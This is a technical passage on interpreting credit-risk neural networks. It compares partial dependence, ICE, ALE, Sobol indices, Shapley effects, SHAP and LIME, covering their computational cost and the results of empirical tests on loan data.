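In the interaction that Pratama and Tseng reported, higher income raised the estimated risk of large loans and lowered that of small ones. The simplest function with this behaviour is a product:

$$f = x_1 x_2$$

Let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ the loan amount, each measured from its average, and suppose for now that they are independent. The partial dependence on income is $x_1$ times the average of $x_2$, which is zero at every income, so the plot is a flat line. The ICE curves are straight lines with slope $x_2$, so they rise for borrowers with above-average loans and fall for those with below-average loans.

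Sobol indices measure importance by how much of the variance of the output $Y$ an input accounts for across the population. There are two for each input:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew only input $i$. The total index $S_{T_i}$ is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew every input except $i$.

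Let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the variances of income and loan amount. The variance of their product is $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$. Knowing income alone leaves the expected output at zero, so income's first-order index is 0. With the loan amount known, the remaining variance is $x_2^2\sigma_1^2$, which averages $\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2$ over all loans, so income's total index is 1. The loan amount has the same two indices. The total indices sum to 2 because each includes the whole interaction.

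An analyst who dropped every input with a first-order index of zero would drop both inputs and have no model left. The total index prevents that mistake, but neither index shows whether an input raises or lowers the output. Replacing $f$ with $-f$ reverses every effect in the model and leaves all the indices unchanged.

### Mortgages with more years left than they began with

Partial dependence and ICE curves vary one input and hold the others fixed, even when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose a lender plots a network's average prediction against remaining mortgage term, up to 25 years. If some of the borrowers took out 15-year mortgages, the average includes predictions for loans with more years left than their original term.

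Let $r$ be the remaining term and $o$ the original term, and suppose that they affect the network's log-odds through

$$0.02\,r + w\max(0,\; r - o)$$

The second part is zero for every real mortgage, so the data cannot determine the weight $w$. Suppose the plot moves three mortgages, with original terms of 15, 20 and 30 years, from 10 to 25 remaining years. Their average log-odds change by $0.3 + 5w$, which is +0.8 if $w$ is 0.1 and −0.2 if $w$ is −0.1. Networks with these two weights would give every real borrower the same score, but the average would rise for one and fall for the other. Kumar and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch's work on this problem in their criticism of interventional SHAP, which also runs models on impossible records.

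Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values across the cases and records how much worse the predictions become. They simulated ten inputs with known coefficients, the first five all equal to 1, and trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases. When the inputs were independent, the importance ranking was correct for both kinds of model. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 1.2, in both kinds of model, while the ranking for a linear model stayed correct.

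Their explanation is that shuffling spreads the records over regions where the model had no data. In a simpler experiment with two correlated inputs, they trained 100 neural networks and found that predictions varied far more between networks in regions without data than in regions with data. Predictions for the shuffled records therefore reflect fluctuations unrelated to the true relationship.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input experiment and got a milder result for neural networks. The importance of the two correlated inputs stayed close to its value for independent inputs, and only the random forest inflated it. They recommend shuffling only the part of an input that the other inputs cannot predict. In a regression with interaction terms on Boston house prices, this cut the importance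 of a zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72. They judged the effect on a neural network to be small overall, although the importance of highway access was about four times as large with unrestricted shuffling.

Part of such a fall occurs because restricted shuffling measures what an input adds to the others, which is little if another input nearly duplicates it. In the ten-input experiment, the exact importance of each correlated input, calculated from the true formula with no extrapolation error, drops from 0.167 to 0.033 when the shuffling respects the correlation. Restricted and unrestricted measures often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes, so a reported importance means little unless the analyst states which kind it is.

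### Small steps among real borrowers

For curves, a common remedy is the accumulated local effects (ALE) plot, which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced. It averages slopes over the borrowers who really have a given value of the input, and then adds them up:

$$ALE_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\, X_j = t\right] dt \;-\; \text{constant}$$

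The analyst divides the input's range into intervals and runs the network twice for each borrower in an interval, once with the input set to the interval's lower end and once with it set to the upper end, leaving the other inputs unchanged. The average difference between the two outputs is the height of that interval's step in the curve. If the input is a mortgage's remaining term and the intervals are one year long, only mortgages that are almost new can be given a remaining term longer than their original term, and the excess is less than a year.

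Apley tested ALE on neural networks trained on 200 cases with two nearly equal inputs. The true response was linear in the first input and quadratic in the second. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in held-out data, as much as the noise allowed. In all 50 repetitions, the ALE curves were close to the truth, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. High accuracy on the held-out data did not prevent these errors, because the partial dependence curves relied on cases that the data did not include.

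An ALE curve is an average, and for the product $x_1x_2$ with independent inputs it is flat, just as partial dependence is. Each step averages over a different group of borrowers, so the whole curve may not resemble any one borrower's response. Suppose $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is loan amount, both standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The ALE curve for income in the same product is then $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)/2$, which is U-shaped when the correlation is positive. This is because more income raises the estimated risk for large loans, which high earners tend to have, and lowers it for small loans, which low earners tend to have. Apley considers the choice between this curve and the flat one largely academic, since nobody should interpret the curve for one input alone when the interaction is this strong.

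### Shares of variance when inputs are correlated

Correlation between inputs also changes what the Sobol indices mean. The output variance divides into separate shares for each input and combination of inputs only if the corresponding parts of the model are uncorrelated. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains that the parts are uncorrelated when the inputs are independent, but generally not otherwise.

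Shapley effects restore shares that are never negative and always add up to one. They apply Shapley's rule to the variance of the output over the whole population, where SHAP applies it to one prediction. The value of a group of inputs $S$ is the share of variance that the group explains:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen (2016) prefers the Shapley value to an earlier way of extending the variance decomposition to dependent inputs, partly because the earlier method could give an input negative importance. The formulas in Iooss and Prieur's (2017) *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* are enough to complete the example of income times loan amount.

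| Measure for income | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat | flat |
| Accumulated local effects | flat | U-shaped |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0.78 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0.22 |
| Shapley effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The function is the same in both columns. With the correlation, the "total" index is smaller than the first-order one, which is impossible for independent inputs. Income is now strongly related to loan size, so it explains a lot on its own but adds little once the loan amount is known.

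Shapley effects share conditional SHAP's drawback of giving credit to inputs that the model does not use. Iooss and Prieur take a model that outputs one input unchanged and add a second, unused input that has correlation $\rho$ with the first. The unused input gets a Shapley effect of $\rho^2/2$, or 0.32 when the correlation is 0.8, although its total Sobol index is zero.

### Reading flat, steep and crossing curves

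A network can use an input even when its average curve is flat. Goldstein and colleagues give an example from a trial of two treatments for depression. On average, their model predicted the same result for both treatments, but for individual patients it predicted differences of up to three points in either direction on the usual symptom scale, which is enough to matter clinically. Flat ICE curves for every individual are much better evidence that the network ignores the input, at least for the records tested.

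If the analyst draws an input independently of the others, its total Sobol index is zero exactly when the model does not depend on it, as Borgonovo and colleagues note. If the analyst keeps the correlations between inputs, the index can be zero even for an input that the network uses heavily. When the debt ratio enters the model twice, as in the earlier example, each copy fully determines the other, so both have a total index of zero. A lender that removed both on that evidence would remove the debt ratio from the model altogether.

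A steep curve shows that the output changes quickly on the scale of the plot. An extra 0.3 in log-odds takes one borrower from a 4% to a 5.3% probability of default and another from 35% to 42%, so the same response looks much steeper for the second borrower on a plot of probabilities. It also matters whether real borrowers fall on the steep part. Hooker and Mentch's experiment with 100 networks suggests a simple check, retraining the network several times from different random starting points. If the steep part changes direction from one network to the next, the data do not determine it. If it persists across networks where there are plenty of borrowers and runs the wrong way, as when larger arrears improve a score, the validator has found a fault in the model.

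The inputs that a model's output is most sensitive to can also differ from those that contribute most to it. In *No silver bullet for AI explainability*, Ponomareva and Caenazzo, of the firm Riskcare, examined a neural network for credit card defaults in several ways. Sensitivity analysis showed that the output responded strongly to late payments, while a method that measures each input's contribution to the output picked out gender, education and marital status. The findings are compatible because how fast an output changes with an input differs from how much the input contributes. But a validator who had run only the sensitivity analysis might not have asked why the network relied on gender. Ponomareva and Caenazzo recommend using the methods together.

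ICE curves that are not parallel are a sign of interaction when the plot shows log-odds. On a plot of probabilities, even the plain scorecard has curves that are not parallel. Crossing is stronger evidence, because two borrowers swap places in the risk ranking as the input changes, and no change of scale can undo that. Two crossing curves may both be rising, so the validator has to check the slopes to see whether the input raises risk for some borrowers and lowers it for others. If it does, the same advice about that input will be wrong for some of them.

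The interaction may exist only in the network and not among borrowers. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a test. The analyst generates 19 artificial datasets from a fitted model without the interaction, trains the same kind of model on each, and hides the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. If someone can pick out the real plot, that is evidence for the interaction, because a random guess would be right only one time in 20. The real plot for the wine network was easy to confuse with some of the others, so the evidence for its interaction was only modest. A network applies an interaction it has learned to every new case, even if the interaction doesn't exist outside the network.

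### Stress tests

In a stress test, a bank estimates its losses in a hypothetical recession by feeding worse inputs into its risk models. A recession changes many inputs together, so it pushes borrowers towards the corners of the cube that one-at-a-time analysis leaves out.

Suppose a borrower in the toy network has 10% utilisation and no inquiries. In one scenario, utilisation rises to 40% and the borrower makes three credit applications.

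| Change | $z$ | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| Utilisation only | −3.3 | 3.6% |
| Inquiries only | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| Sum of the two separate effects | −2.8 | 5.7% |
| Both together | −1.8 | 14.2% |

A risk manager who added up the separate effects would expect 5.7% of such borrowers to default, but the network's estimate for the scenario is 14.2%. Taken alone, the rise in utilisation even appears to reduce defaults.

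Global measures avoid this error, but they depend on how much each input varies in the sample. Arrears may account for little of the variance in a portfolio from good years because few borrowers are behind. A low Sobol index from such a sample does not show that arrears will matter little in a recession. The analyst would have to recompute the index with the ranges and correlations of the recession scenario, and the correlations may well be different in a crisis.

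The safest course is to run the whole scenario through the network, changing linked fields together. If balances rise, utilisation must rise too, and no loan's remaining term can exceed its original term. The analyst should then count how many past borrowers resembled the stressed ones. If there were hardly any, the 14.2% is itself an extrapolation, and a retrained network that fits past loans equally well might give a quite different figure.

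## How many model runs a reliable answer takes

SHAP, LIME and sensitivity analysis all run the network on altered records, so the number of runs is a common measure of how much computation each method needs. The counts below are for a network with 19 inputs, like Tejero's mortgage network, and a background sample of 4,000 borrowers.

| Method | Model runs | Covers | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
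| Slopes from small steps | 20 | One applicant | The direction of very small changes |
| Individual curves (ICE), 20 points per input | 380 | One applicant | The response to each input, with the others fixed |
| LIME, library default | 5,000 | One applicant | One fitted coefficient per listed input |
| Sobol indices, N = 1,000 | 21,000 | Population | Shares of variance, without direction |
| Accumulated local effects | 152,000 | Population | Average curves that stay near real borrowers |
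| Permutation SHAP, one order and its reverse | 160,000 | One applicant | Attributions, exact if inputs interact only in pairs |
| Partial dependence, 20 points per input | 1.52 million | Population | Average curves, plus every borrower's ICE curves |
| Kernel SHAP, library default | 8.3 million | One applicant | Approximate attributions |
| Exact SHAP | 2.1 billion | One applicant | Exact attributions for this background sample |
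| Grid with ten levels per input | 10¹⁹ | Everyone | The output at every combination of the levels |

Most of these figures are simple products. Exact SHAP runs the network on all 4,000 background cases for each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subsets of the inputs. Partial dependence runs it for each of 4,000 borrowers with each of the 19 inputs set to 20 values in turn. The usual procedure for Sobol indices draws two samples of $N$ records and builds one hybrid sample per input by copying that input's values from one sample into the other. This takes $N(d+2)$ runs for $d$ inputs. At $N$ = 1,000, the estimates are typically off by a few hundredths, which is accurate enough to find the main inputs but not to distinguish an index of 0.02 from zero.

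More runs do not necessarily give a more useful answer. Partial dependence produces 76,000 individual curves as an intermediate step, using less than a fifth of the runs that Kernel SHAP uses by default on one applicant. In the tabular experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, each SHAP explanation used 50,000 runs (500 subsets times 100 background cases) but gave little information about which way the output would move. The experiments found the true answer by running the network on 20 nearby values of the input in question.

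Whether a given number of runs is practical depends on the size of the network. Tejero's network has about 25,000 parameters, so one run takes roughly 50,000 arithmetic operations. A processor that sustains ten trillion operations a second could do the arithmetic for one exact SHAP explanation in about ten seconds. At that rate, explaining all 3.2 million of his mortgages would take a year. A network 10,000 times larger would take more than a day per applicant.

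A lender can also make the exact calculation much smaller. With a single reference case instead of 4,000, it takes 524,288 runs. If the lender combines linked fields into eight blocks, there are only 256 subsets, and the calculation requires about a million runs with the full background sample. The R function *kernelshap* computes exact values by default for up to eight inputs, with a default background of 200 cases.

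### Sampling the orders

Nineteen inputs can become known in about 10¹⁷ different orders, and permutation sampling draws a few of them at random. The R function *permshap* works like this:

1. Draw a random order of the inputs and start with all of them at the applicant's values.
2. Switch the inputs to their background values one at a time, following the order. After each switch, run the network on every background case and average the outputs.
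3. Switch the inputs back to the applicant's values in the same order, again running the network at each step.
4. Credit each change in the average to the input that has just switched. Each input now has two contributions, and their average is its estimated attribution.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the results.

A cycle down the list of features and back up covers one order of adding them and its reverse. According to the SHAP library's documentation, a cycle takes $2(d+1)$ evaluations of the whole background sample, where $d$ is the number of features. With 19 features and 4,000 background rows, that is 40 × 4,000 = 160,000 model runs.

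One cycle is enough if no more than two inputs interact at a time. The library's manual had long stated this, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved it in *Shapley Values*. In the earlier example, a low income and a high debt ratio together add 12. One order credits the 12 to income and the reverse order credits it to the debt ratio, so averaging the two gives each input the correct 6.

Now suppose the 12 applies only when income, the debt ratio and arrears are all bad. The correct share is 4 each. If the features are added in the order income, debt ratio, arrears, the 12 goes to arrears. In the reverse order, it goes to income. Averaging the two gives estimates of 6 for income, 0 for the debt ratio and 6 for arrears, so the debt ratio seems irrelevant.

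More orders reduce the error, but slowly. In this example, the typical error for each of the three inputs is $2.83/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ pairs of orders.

| Pairs of orders | Typical error | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.6 million |
| 100 | 0.28 | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 160 million |

An error of 0.89 matters if the next reason is close enough for the error to swap their order. If a fourth input independently adds 3.5, the debt ratio should rank above it, but with ten pairs the debt ratio would rank below it about 21% of the time. With 100 pairs, that falls to about 4%.

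Checking completeness does not catch such errors, because the changes along any order add up to the full gap. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples, three interacting inputs had exact attributions of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, while a single pair of orders gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34. Both sets sum to 0.27, so a validator who checked only the sum would accept either.

### Kernel SHAP as a regression

Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead of orders. For each subset, it averages the network's outputs over the background sample, as in the interventional calculation. It then fits a linear model to these averages, with one coefficient per input, and forces the coefficients to sum to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the background average. The coefficients are the attributions. A subset that contains $s$ of the $d$ inputs has the weight

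$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

With these weights, a regression on all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. In the toy network, utilisation alone added 0.9 and inquiries alone added 0. The regression finds the two numbers closest to these that sum to the full gap of 2.4. They are 1.65 and 0.75, the same values as before.

With 19 inputs, a subset with one known input has about 24,000 times the weight of a subset with nine. There are so many more subsets of nine that the middle sizes still get many of the draws, but about 30% of draws go to subsets with only one input known or only one unknown.

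By default, the SHAP library draws $2d + 2{,}048$ subsets for a model with $d$ inputs. For 19 inputs, that is 2,086 subsets, or 0.4% of the total, which require 8.3 million model runs with the full background sample. The documentation advises summarising a large background, for instance with a single reference value or a few cluster centres. This reduces the number of runs but changes what the applicant is compared with.

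Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP has also defaulted to selecting ten inputs and giving the others attributions of zero. At least nine of our 19 attributions would therefore be zero, however the network uses those inputs. The other ten would make up the difference, because the total must still equal the gap.

### How the error shrinks

Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the error of both methods falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. They also derived formulas for the size of the error. In a test with four inputs, the formula for Kernel SHAP matched the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates even at 256 samples, the smallest size they tried. A lender can therefore calculate error bars for its attributions from runs it has already made.

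Neither method was clearly better. With ten inputs, permutation sampling had the smaller error per sample, but each sample required evaluating 20 subsets, compared with two for Kernel SHAP with pairing. For the same number of evaluations, Kernel SHAP was more accurate. One structural advantage of permutation sampling is that the first ordering of the inputs gives the exact attribution for any input that interacts with no others. The example with three interacting inputs also had two that interacted only with each other. Permutation sampling immediately got both exactly right, while Kernel SHAP with 100 samples gave one of them −0.859 instead of −0.815.

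Pairing means evaluating each sampled subset together with its complement, all the other inputs. Covert and Lee proposed it in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) and found that it sped up convergence substantially. For a variant of Kernel SHAP that is easier to analyse, they proved that under a certain condition pairing reduces the variance for the same number of evaluations.

Later refinements seem to bring smaller gains. The method in Aanes (2026), *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, avoids drawing the same subset twice, but it performs about as well as an existing R package that allows repeats. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) blends each new estimate into a running average, which reduces the variance and helps the user decide when to stop sampling.

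For reason codes, it is sensible to stop sampling once the gap between the last reason on the notice and the first one left off is well above the error in that gap. A fixed number of samples will be too many for some applicants and too few for others. If two reasons are nearly tied, no practical number of runs will separate them, and the notice might as well list both.

A ranking can be wrong for reasons other than too few runs. Huang and Marques-Silva found the mismatch between the SHAP software and exact values in Boolean circuits, a class of models for which exact calculation is fast. They computed the exact values assuming that all input combinations were equally likely. If the software's background sample did not fit that assumption, part of the mismatch came from using a different comparison group and would have remained after any number of runs.

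### Why there is no shortcut to exact values

Some models have algorithms that compute exact SHAP values without going through all the subsets, but neural networks in general almost certainly do not. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, unless some long-standing beliefs in computer science are wrong, no algorithm can compute exact values for every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size and number of inputs. This holds even for the simplest version of SHAP, which uses a single reference case.

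The proof uses a voting problem. Members of a committee have different numbers of votes, and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. Finding out whether a particular member can ever decide the outcome may require searching a huge number of combinations of the other members. A small network can represent the committee, with one input per member, and a member's Shapley value is above a certain threshold exactly when that member can decide the outcome. A fast method for computing exact SHAP values would therefore also solve the voting problem quickly.

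Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, note that computing exact SHAP values is hard even for a single sigmoid neuron with yes-or-no inputs. Logistic regression is such a neuron, so exact SHAP is hard in general for a scorecard's probability of default. For the scorecard's log-odds, it takes only one subtraction and one multiplication per input, which is another reason to explain scores on the log-odds scale.

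| Model | Exact interventional SHAP |
|---|---|
| Linear model, including a scorecard's log-odds | Fast |
| Decision tree, or an ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs | Fast |
| Tree ensemble that outputs a class by voting | Hard |
| Single sigmoid neuron | Hard |
| Binarised network with one hidden layer | Hard |
| Binarised network of fixed width | Polynomial |

Conditional SHAP is harder to compute, and is intractable even for a single decision tree when the input distribution comes from a finite dataset, as it normally would at a bank.

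In a binarised network, every weight and every signal between units is either +1 or −1. The tensor-network study found that computing time depends more on the number of units per layer than on the number of layers. Its algorithm takes time proportional to $R^W$, where $W$ is the width and $R$ measures how many of a unit's inputs must agree before it switches on. The algorithm is therefore useful for narrow networks with many inputs. Tejero's network has 128 units per layer, so even if it were binarised and $R$ were only 2, the time would be proportional to 2¹²⁸, and going through the 2¹⁹ subsets would be far quicker.

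All these results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case. They do not rule out an exact calculation with 19 inputs, but each further input doubles the number of runs, and 30 inputs would take 4.3 trillion. Sampling avoids this doubling because it produces only an approximate answer. Each additional input adds just two evaluations of the background sample to each pair of orders.

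### Testing for a response directly

Someone who wants to know whether the network responds to certain inputs can skip the attributions and try random changes. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs this takes. Suppose the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of input. The analyst wants to know whether moving $p$ inputs, each by up to $\delta$, can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$, or whether it never rises at all. The test draws $n$ random records from that neighbourhood and reports a response if the output rises for any of them. It never raises a false alarm, and their Theorem 5.1, in the general form given in the appendix, puts its chance of detecting a real response at

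$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some record, it cannot fall all the way back within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$, so the test would detect a rise anywhere in a cube with sides of $2\varepsilon/L$ around that record. The fraction in the formula relates the side of this cube to the side of the whole neighbourhood.

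In their example, $L$ is 1, the change to detect is 1% and the inputs move by up to 5%, so the fraction is 0.4.

| Inputs moved together | Chance that one random record detects the response | Runs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 22,000 |
| 19 | 0.00000003 | 84 million |

Bilodeau and colleagues give "roughly 20,000" for ten inputs and more than 90% detection. Exactly 20,000 runs would give 88%.

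These figures are too low if the response is at the edge of the neighbourhood, because part of the cube lies outside the neighbourhood. When the output is highest in a corner, only half of each side remains, so the 0.4 becomes 0.2 and ten inputs need about 22 million runs. Doubling $L$ has the same effect. The output is highest in a corner whenever each input pushes it in a constant direction, so this case is not unusual. In a monotone network, the analyst knows which corner that is and can settle the question with one run there.

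For an unconstrained network, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, however the records are chosen. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a lower limit, which for 19 inputs is about 470,000 runs for 90% detection without false alarms, even if every run also returns the network's slopes. The proof divides the neighbourhood into 2¹⁹ boxes and places a small bump in one of them, which does not affect the slopes measured in the others.

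The test takes many runs because the network may respond only to a particular combination of changes. Testing each of the 19 inputs separately takes about 95 runs by the formula, or some 200 if the response is at the edge. A lender that wants to know whether one input matters for one applicant, with everything else fixed, can get a reliable answer from very few runs if it has a believable value for $L$.

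### What access to the weights adds

Someone who can only submit records and read scores, as may happen with a vendor's model, has to estimate each slope by changing one input slightly and seeing how much the score changes. For 19 inputs, that takes 20 runs, one for the applicant's original record and one for each changed input.

If the weights are available, a single backward pass gives all 19 slopes. It works from the output back to the inputs, multiplying by the weights and dropping any ReLU unit that is switched off. For the toy applicant with 80% utilisation and three inquiries, the pass gives slopes of 0.3 per tenth of the limit used and 0.5 per inquiry. In larger networks, a backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs, however many inputs there are. Calculating slopes for all 4,000 borrowers in the background sample would take 4,000 passes, while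 estimating them with small steps would take 80,000 runs.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the slope of a network's output with respect to an input always shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in that input, which SHAP cannot guarantee. To see the effect of a larger change, such as opening another credit card, the lender still has to run the network on the changed record.

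### Faster approximations for networks

Backward passes can also produce attributions. GradientSHAP uses them to average the model's slopes at random points between the applicant and the background cases. Sarpong and Commey describe it as "approximate but inexpensive". More samples make it more precise, but it converges to an averaged version of Integrated Gradients, which can differ from the Shapley values when inputs interact.

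Deep SHAP makes roughly one forward and one backward pass per background case, so about 4,000 of each replace Kernel SHAP's 8.3 million runs. It needs so few because it treats each hidden unit as if its output changed linearly between the background case and the applicant. In the toy example, moving from someone with no utilisation and no inquiries to the applicant raises the sum entering the second hidden unit by 11, with 8 from utilisation and 3 from inquiries, and raises the unit's output by 8. Deep SHAP splits the increase in output between utilisation and inquiries in the ratio 8 to 3.

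| | Utilisation | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.65 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.31 | 1.09 | 2.4 |

Inquiries alone cannot cross the threshold, but the straight line leaves the threshold out, so it attributes too much to inquiries. The total is still correct, and more computation would not reduce the difference between the two rows.

A learned explainer moves most of the computation to an earlier training stage. FastSHAP, for example, trains a second network on Kernel SHAP's regression problem, using many borrowers and random subsets. The second network then produces all 19 attributions for a new applicant in one pass. This suits a bank that wants to explain a whole portfolio, since even one pair of orders for each of 3.2 million mortgages would take about 500 billion model runs. For a few thousand refusals, sampling is practical and training a second network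 may not be worthwhile.

The drawback of a learned explainer is that its explanations are themselves predictions, and a lender that doubts one cannot shrink the error bars with more runs, as it could with sampling. Running the explainer again returns the same numbers. Its errors are likely to be largest for unusual applicants, who were rare in its training data, and the lender has to retrain it when the credit model changes. The lender can check it by computing exact values for a few hundred applicants, including unusual ones. With one reference case, each applicant's exact values take the same 524,288 runs as before.

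## What tests on credit data found

Tests on real loan records show how these methods behave on models similar to those lenders use. Most of these tests apply the methods to tree ensembles. The most thorough test on a neural network alone is Tejero's study at the Bank of Spain, which is the source of the mortgage network in earlier examples.

### A neural network for 3.2 million mortgages

Tejero took 3,184,956 mortgages from Spain's central credit register, and about 19,400 of them (0.61%) were in default in January 2019. The network had 19 inputs and two hidden layers, and it reached an AUC of 89.96% on validation data. He explained it with partial dependence, individual curves, accumulated local effects (ALE), LIME and SHAP.

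For the borrower's age, partial dependence and ALE gave the same curve, which matched both the network's average prediction and the actual default rate at each age. LIME and SHAP gave similar effects for age across borrowers, and these were also consistent with the curve.

The results for loan principal were harder to interpret. Partial dependence and ALE plots did not show the non-monotonic pattern in default rates mentioned earlier, although the network's average predictions followed it. The plots may still be right, because the network could reproduce the pattern through other inputs that tend to vary with loan size. Those inputs affect the average prediction for mortgages of a given size, but a partial dependence plot changes only the principal. A plot that varied initial and remaining principal together did not explain the mismatch.

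Missing data caused a similar mismatch. The gender field had a third category for missing values, and partial dependence gave this category the opposite effect from the one in the average predictions. Of the 354,172 mortgages with no recorded gender, 15,203 also had no recorded age, and age was never missing when gender was recorded. Real records with a missing gender therefore differ from others in more than the gender field, but the plot changes only that field.

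### LIME's settings and SHAP's noise

Tejero explained one borrower with LIME three times, changing only how the software sorted numerical inputs into bins. These are the five largest coefficients each time:

| Rank | Four bins | Ten bins | No bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous default, −0.548 | Previous default, −0.551 | Previous default, −0.519 |
| 2 | Loan status, −0.521 | Loan status, −0.519 | Loan status, −0.476 |
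| 3 | Age, +0.130 | Collateral coverage, −0.062 | Initial principal, −0.076 |
| 4 | Collateral coverage, −0.061 | Country of birth, −0.040 | Collateral coverage, −0.055 |
| 5 | Remaining principal, −0.048 | Remaining principal, −0.028 | Age, +0.048 |

The top two inputs kept their ranks, but both lowered this borrower's estimated risk, and a refusal notice would need the inputs that raised it. With four bins, the first input that raised the risk is age. With ten bins, it is initial principal, at +0.019, and age is not among the ten inputs listed. Each explanation used 100,000 artificial records, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause of the difference.

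The negative coefficient for initial principal in the last column is consistent with the positive ones. Without bins, the effect is the coefficient times the borrower's standardised value. Both were negative here, so the effect is positive. In another example, the collateral amount had the third-largest coefficient but no effect, because its value for that borrower was zero. Changing the number of inputs in the explanation changed everything below the top two, while changing the kernel width made no important difference.

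LIME's explanations were fairly steady when its settings were fixed. Tejero repeated one LIME explanation 1,000 times, using 5,000 artificial records each time. Tejero also repeated one SHAP explanation 20 times, using the same background sample of 4,000 mortgages.

| Method | Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Loan status | −0.280 | 0.018 | 6% |
| LIME | Loan purpose | 0.083 | 0.009 | 11% |
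| LIME | Resident type | −0.049 | 0.007 | 14% |
| SHAP | Previous default | −0.0250 | 0.0012 | 5% |
| SHAP | Province | 0.0363 | 0.0099 | 27% |
| SHAP | Original maturity | −0.0277 | 0.0110 | 40% |

A single SHAP run could easily give original maturity a value anywhere between −0.006 and −0.050. LIME was generally steadier here and needed far fewer model runs, despite its reputation as the noisier method.

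The choice of background sample added to SHAP's variation. With the fixed sample of 4,000, previous default had one of the six largest attributions. With one fixed sample of 1,000, it dropped out of the top six, so its average size was no more than about 0.016. When each run drew a new sample of 1,000, its attribution averaged −0.0291 with a standard deviation of 0.0123, ten times the standard deviation in the table. Tejero concluded that a smaller sample did not significantly affect the explanations, which seems fair for most of the inputs but not for previous default.

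### Loan status, second or fifteenth

Tejero averaged the size of each input's effect over 4,000 mortgages and compared the results with how well the input predicts default by itself and how much accuracy the model loses without it. The largest disagreement was over loan status.

| Measure | Previous default | Loan status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value alone | 1.304 (1st) | 0.903 (2nd) | 0.158 (5th) |
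| Accuracy lost on removal | 7.071 (1st) | 1.224 (2nd) | 0.266 (7th) |
| LIME | 5.089 (1st) | 4.615 (2nd) | 0.349 (5th) |
| SHAP | 6.854 (1st) | 0.718 (15th) | 4.417 (2nd) |

The rows use different units, so only the ranks and shares are comparable. Loan status accounts for 35% of LIME's total across all 19 inputs and less than 2% of SHAP's. Tejero concluded that SHAP had failed to capture a very relevant input.

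The results may also differ because the two methods made different comparisons. Suppose 1% of mortgages have an unusual status, such as being behind on payments, and that this adds 0.5 to the network's output. SHAP compares each borrower with the average. It gives −0.005 to borrowers with a normal status and +0.495 to the rest, so the average size is about 0.01. LIME compares the borrower's category with the other categories, so its coefficient is about 0.5 in size for everyone. Both results would be correct, and they would differ by a factor of 50 only because the unusual status is rare. Rarity may not fully explain the difference, since SHAP still ranked previous default first. But a low average SHAP value does not show that a network ignores an input, because the input may change the output a lot for a few borrowers.

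When an effect appeared in both the LIME and SHAP explanations for an individual borrower, it had the same direction in both. Tejero concluded that the methods are useful and generally compatible but need careful assessment.

### A hundred retrained tree ensembles

Banks retrain their models, and an explanation that changes each time would be hard to defend. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) tested whether SHAP explanations change by training 100 boosted-tree models that differed only in their random seed. They used a public dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 77.4% and 78.1%. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the 79 inputs by the sum of their absolute SHAP values over all accounts.

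| Input | Position in the 100 rankings |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | First in 96, second in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | Second in 93, otherwise first or third |
| Latest bill | Third to fifth |
| Latest payment | Third to seventh |
| Use of revolving credit in August | Fifteenth to sixty-first |
| Payment eight months late in April | Last in all 100 |

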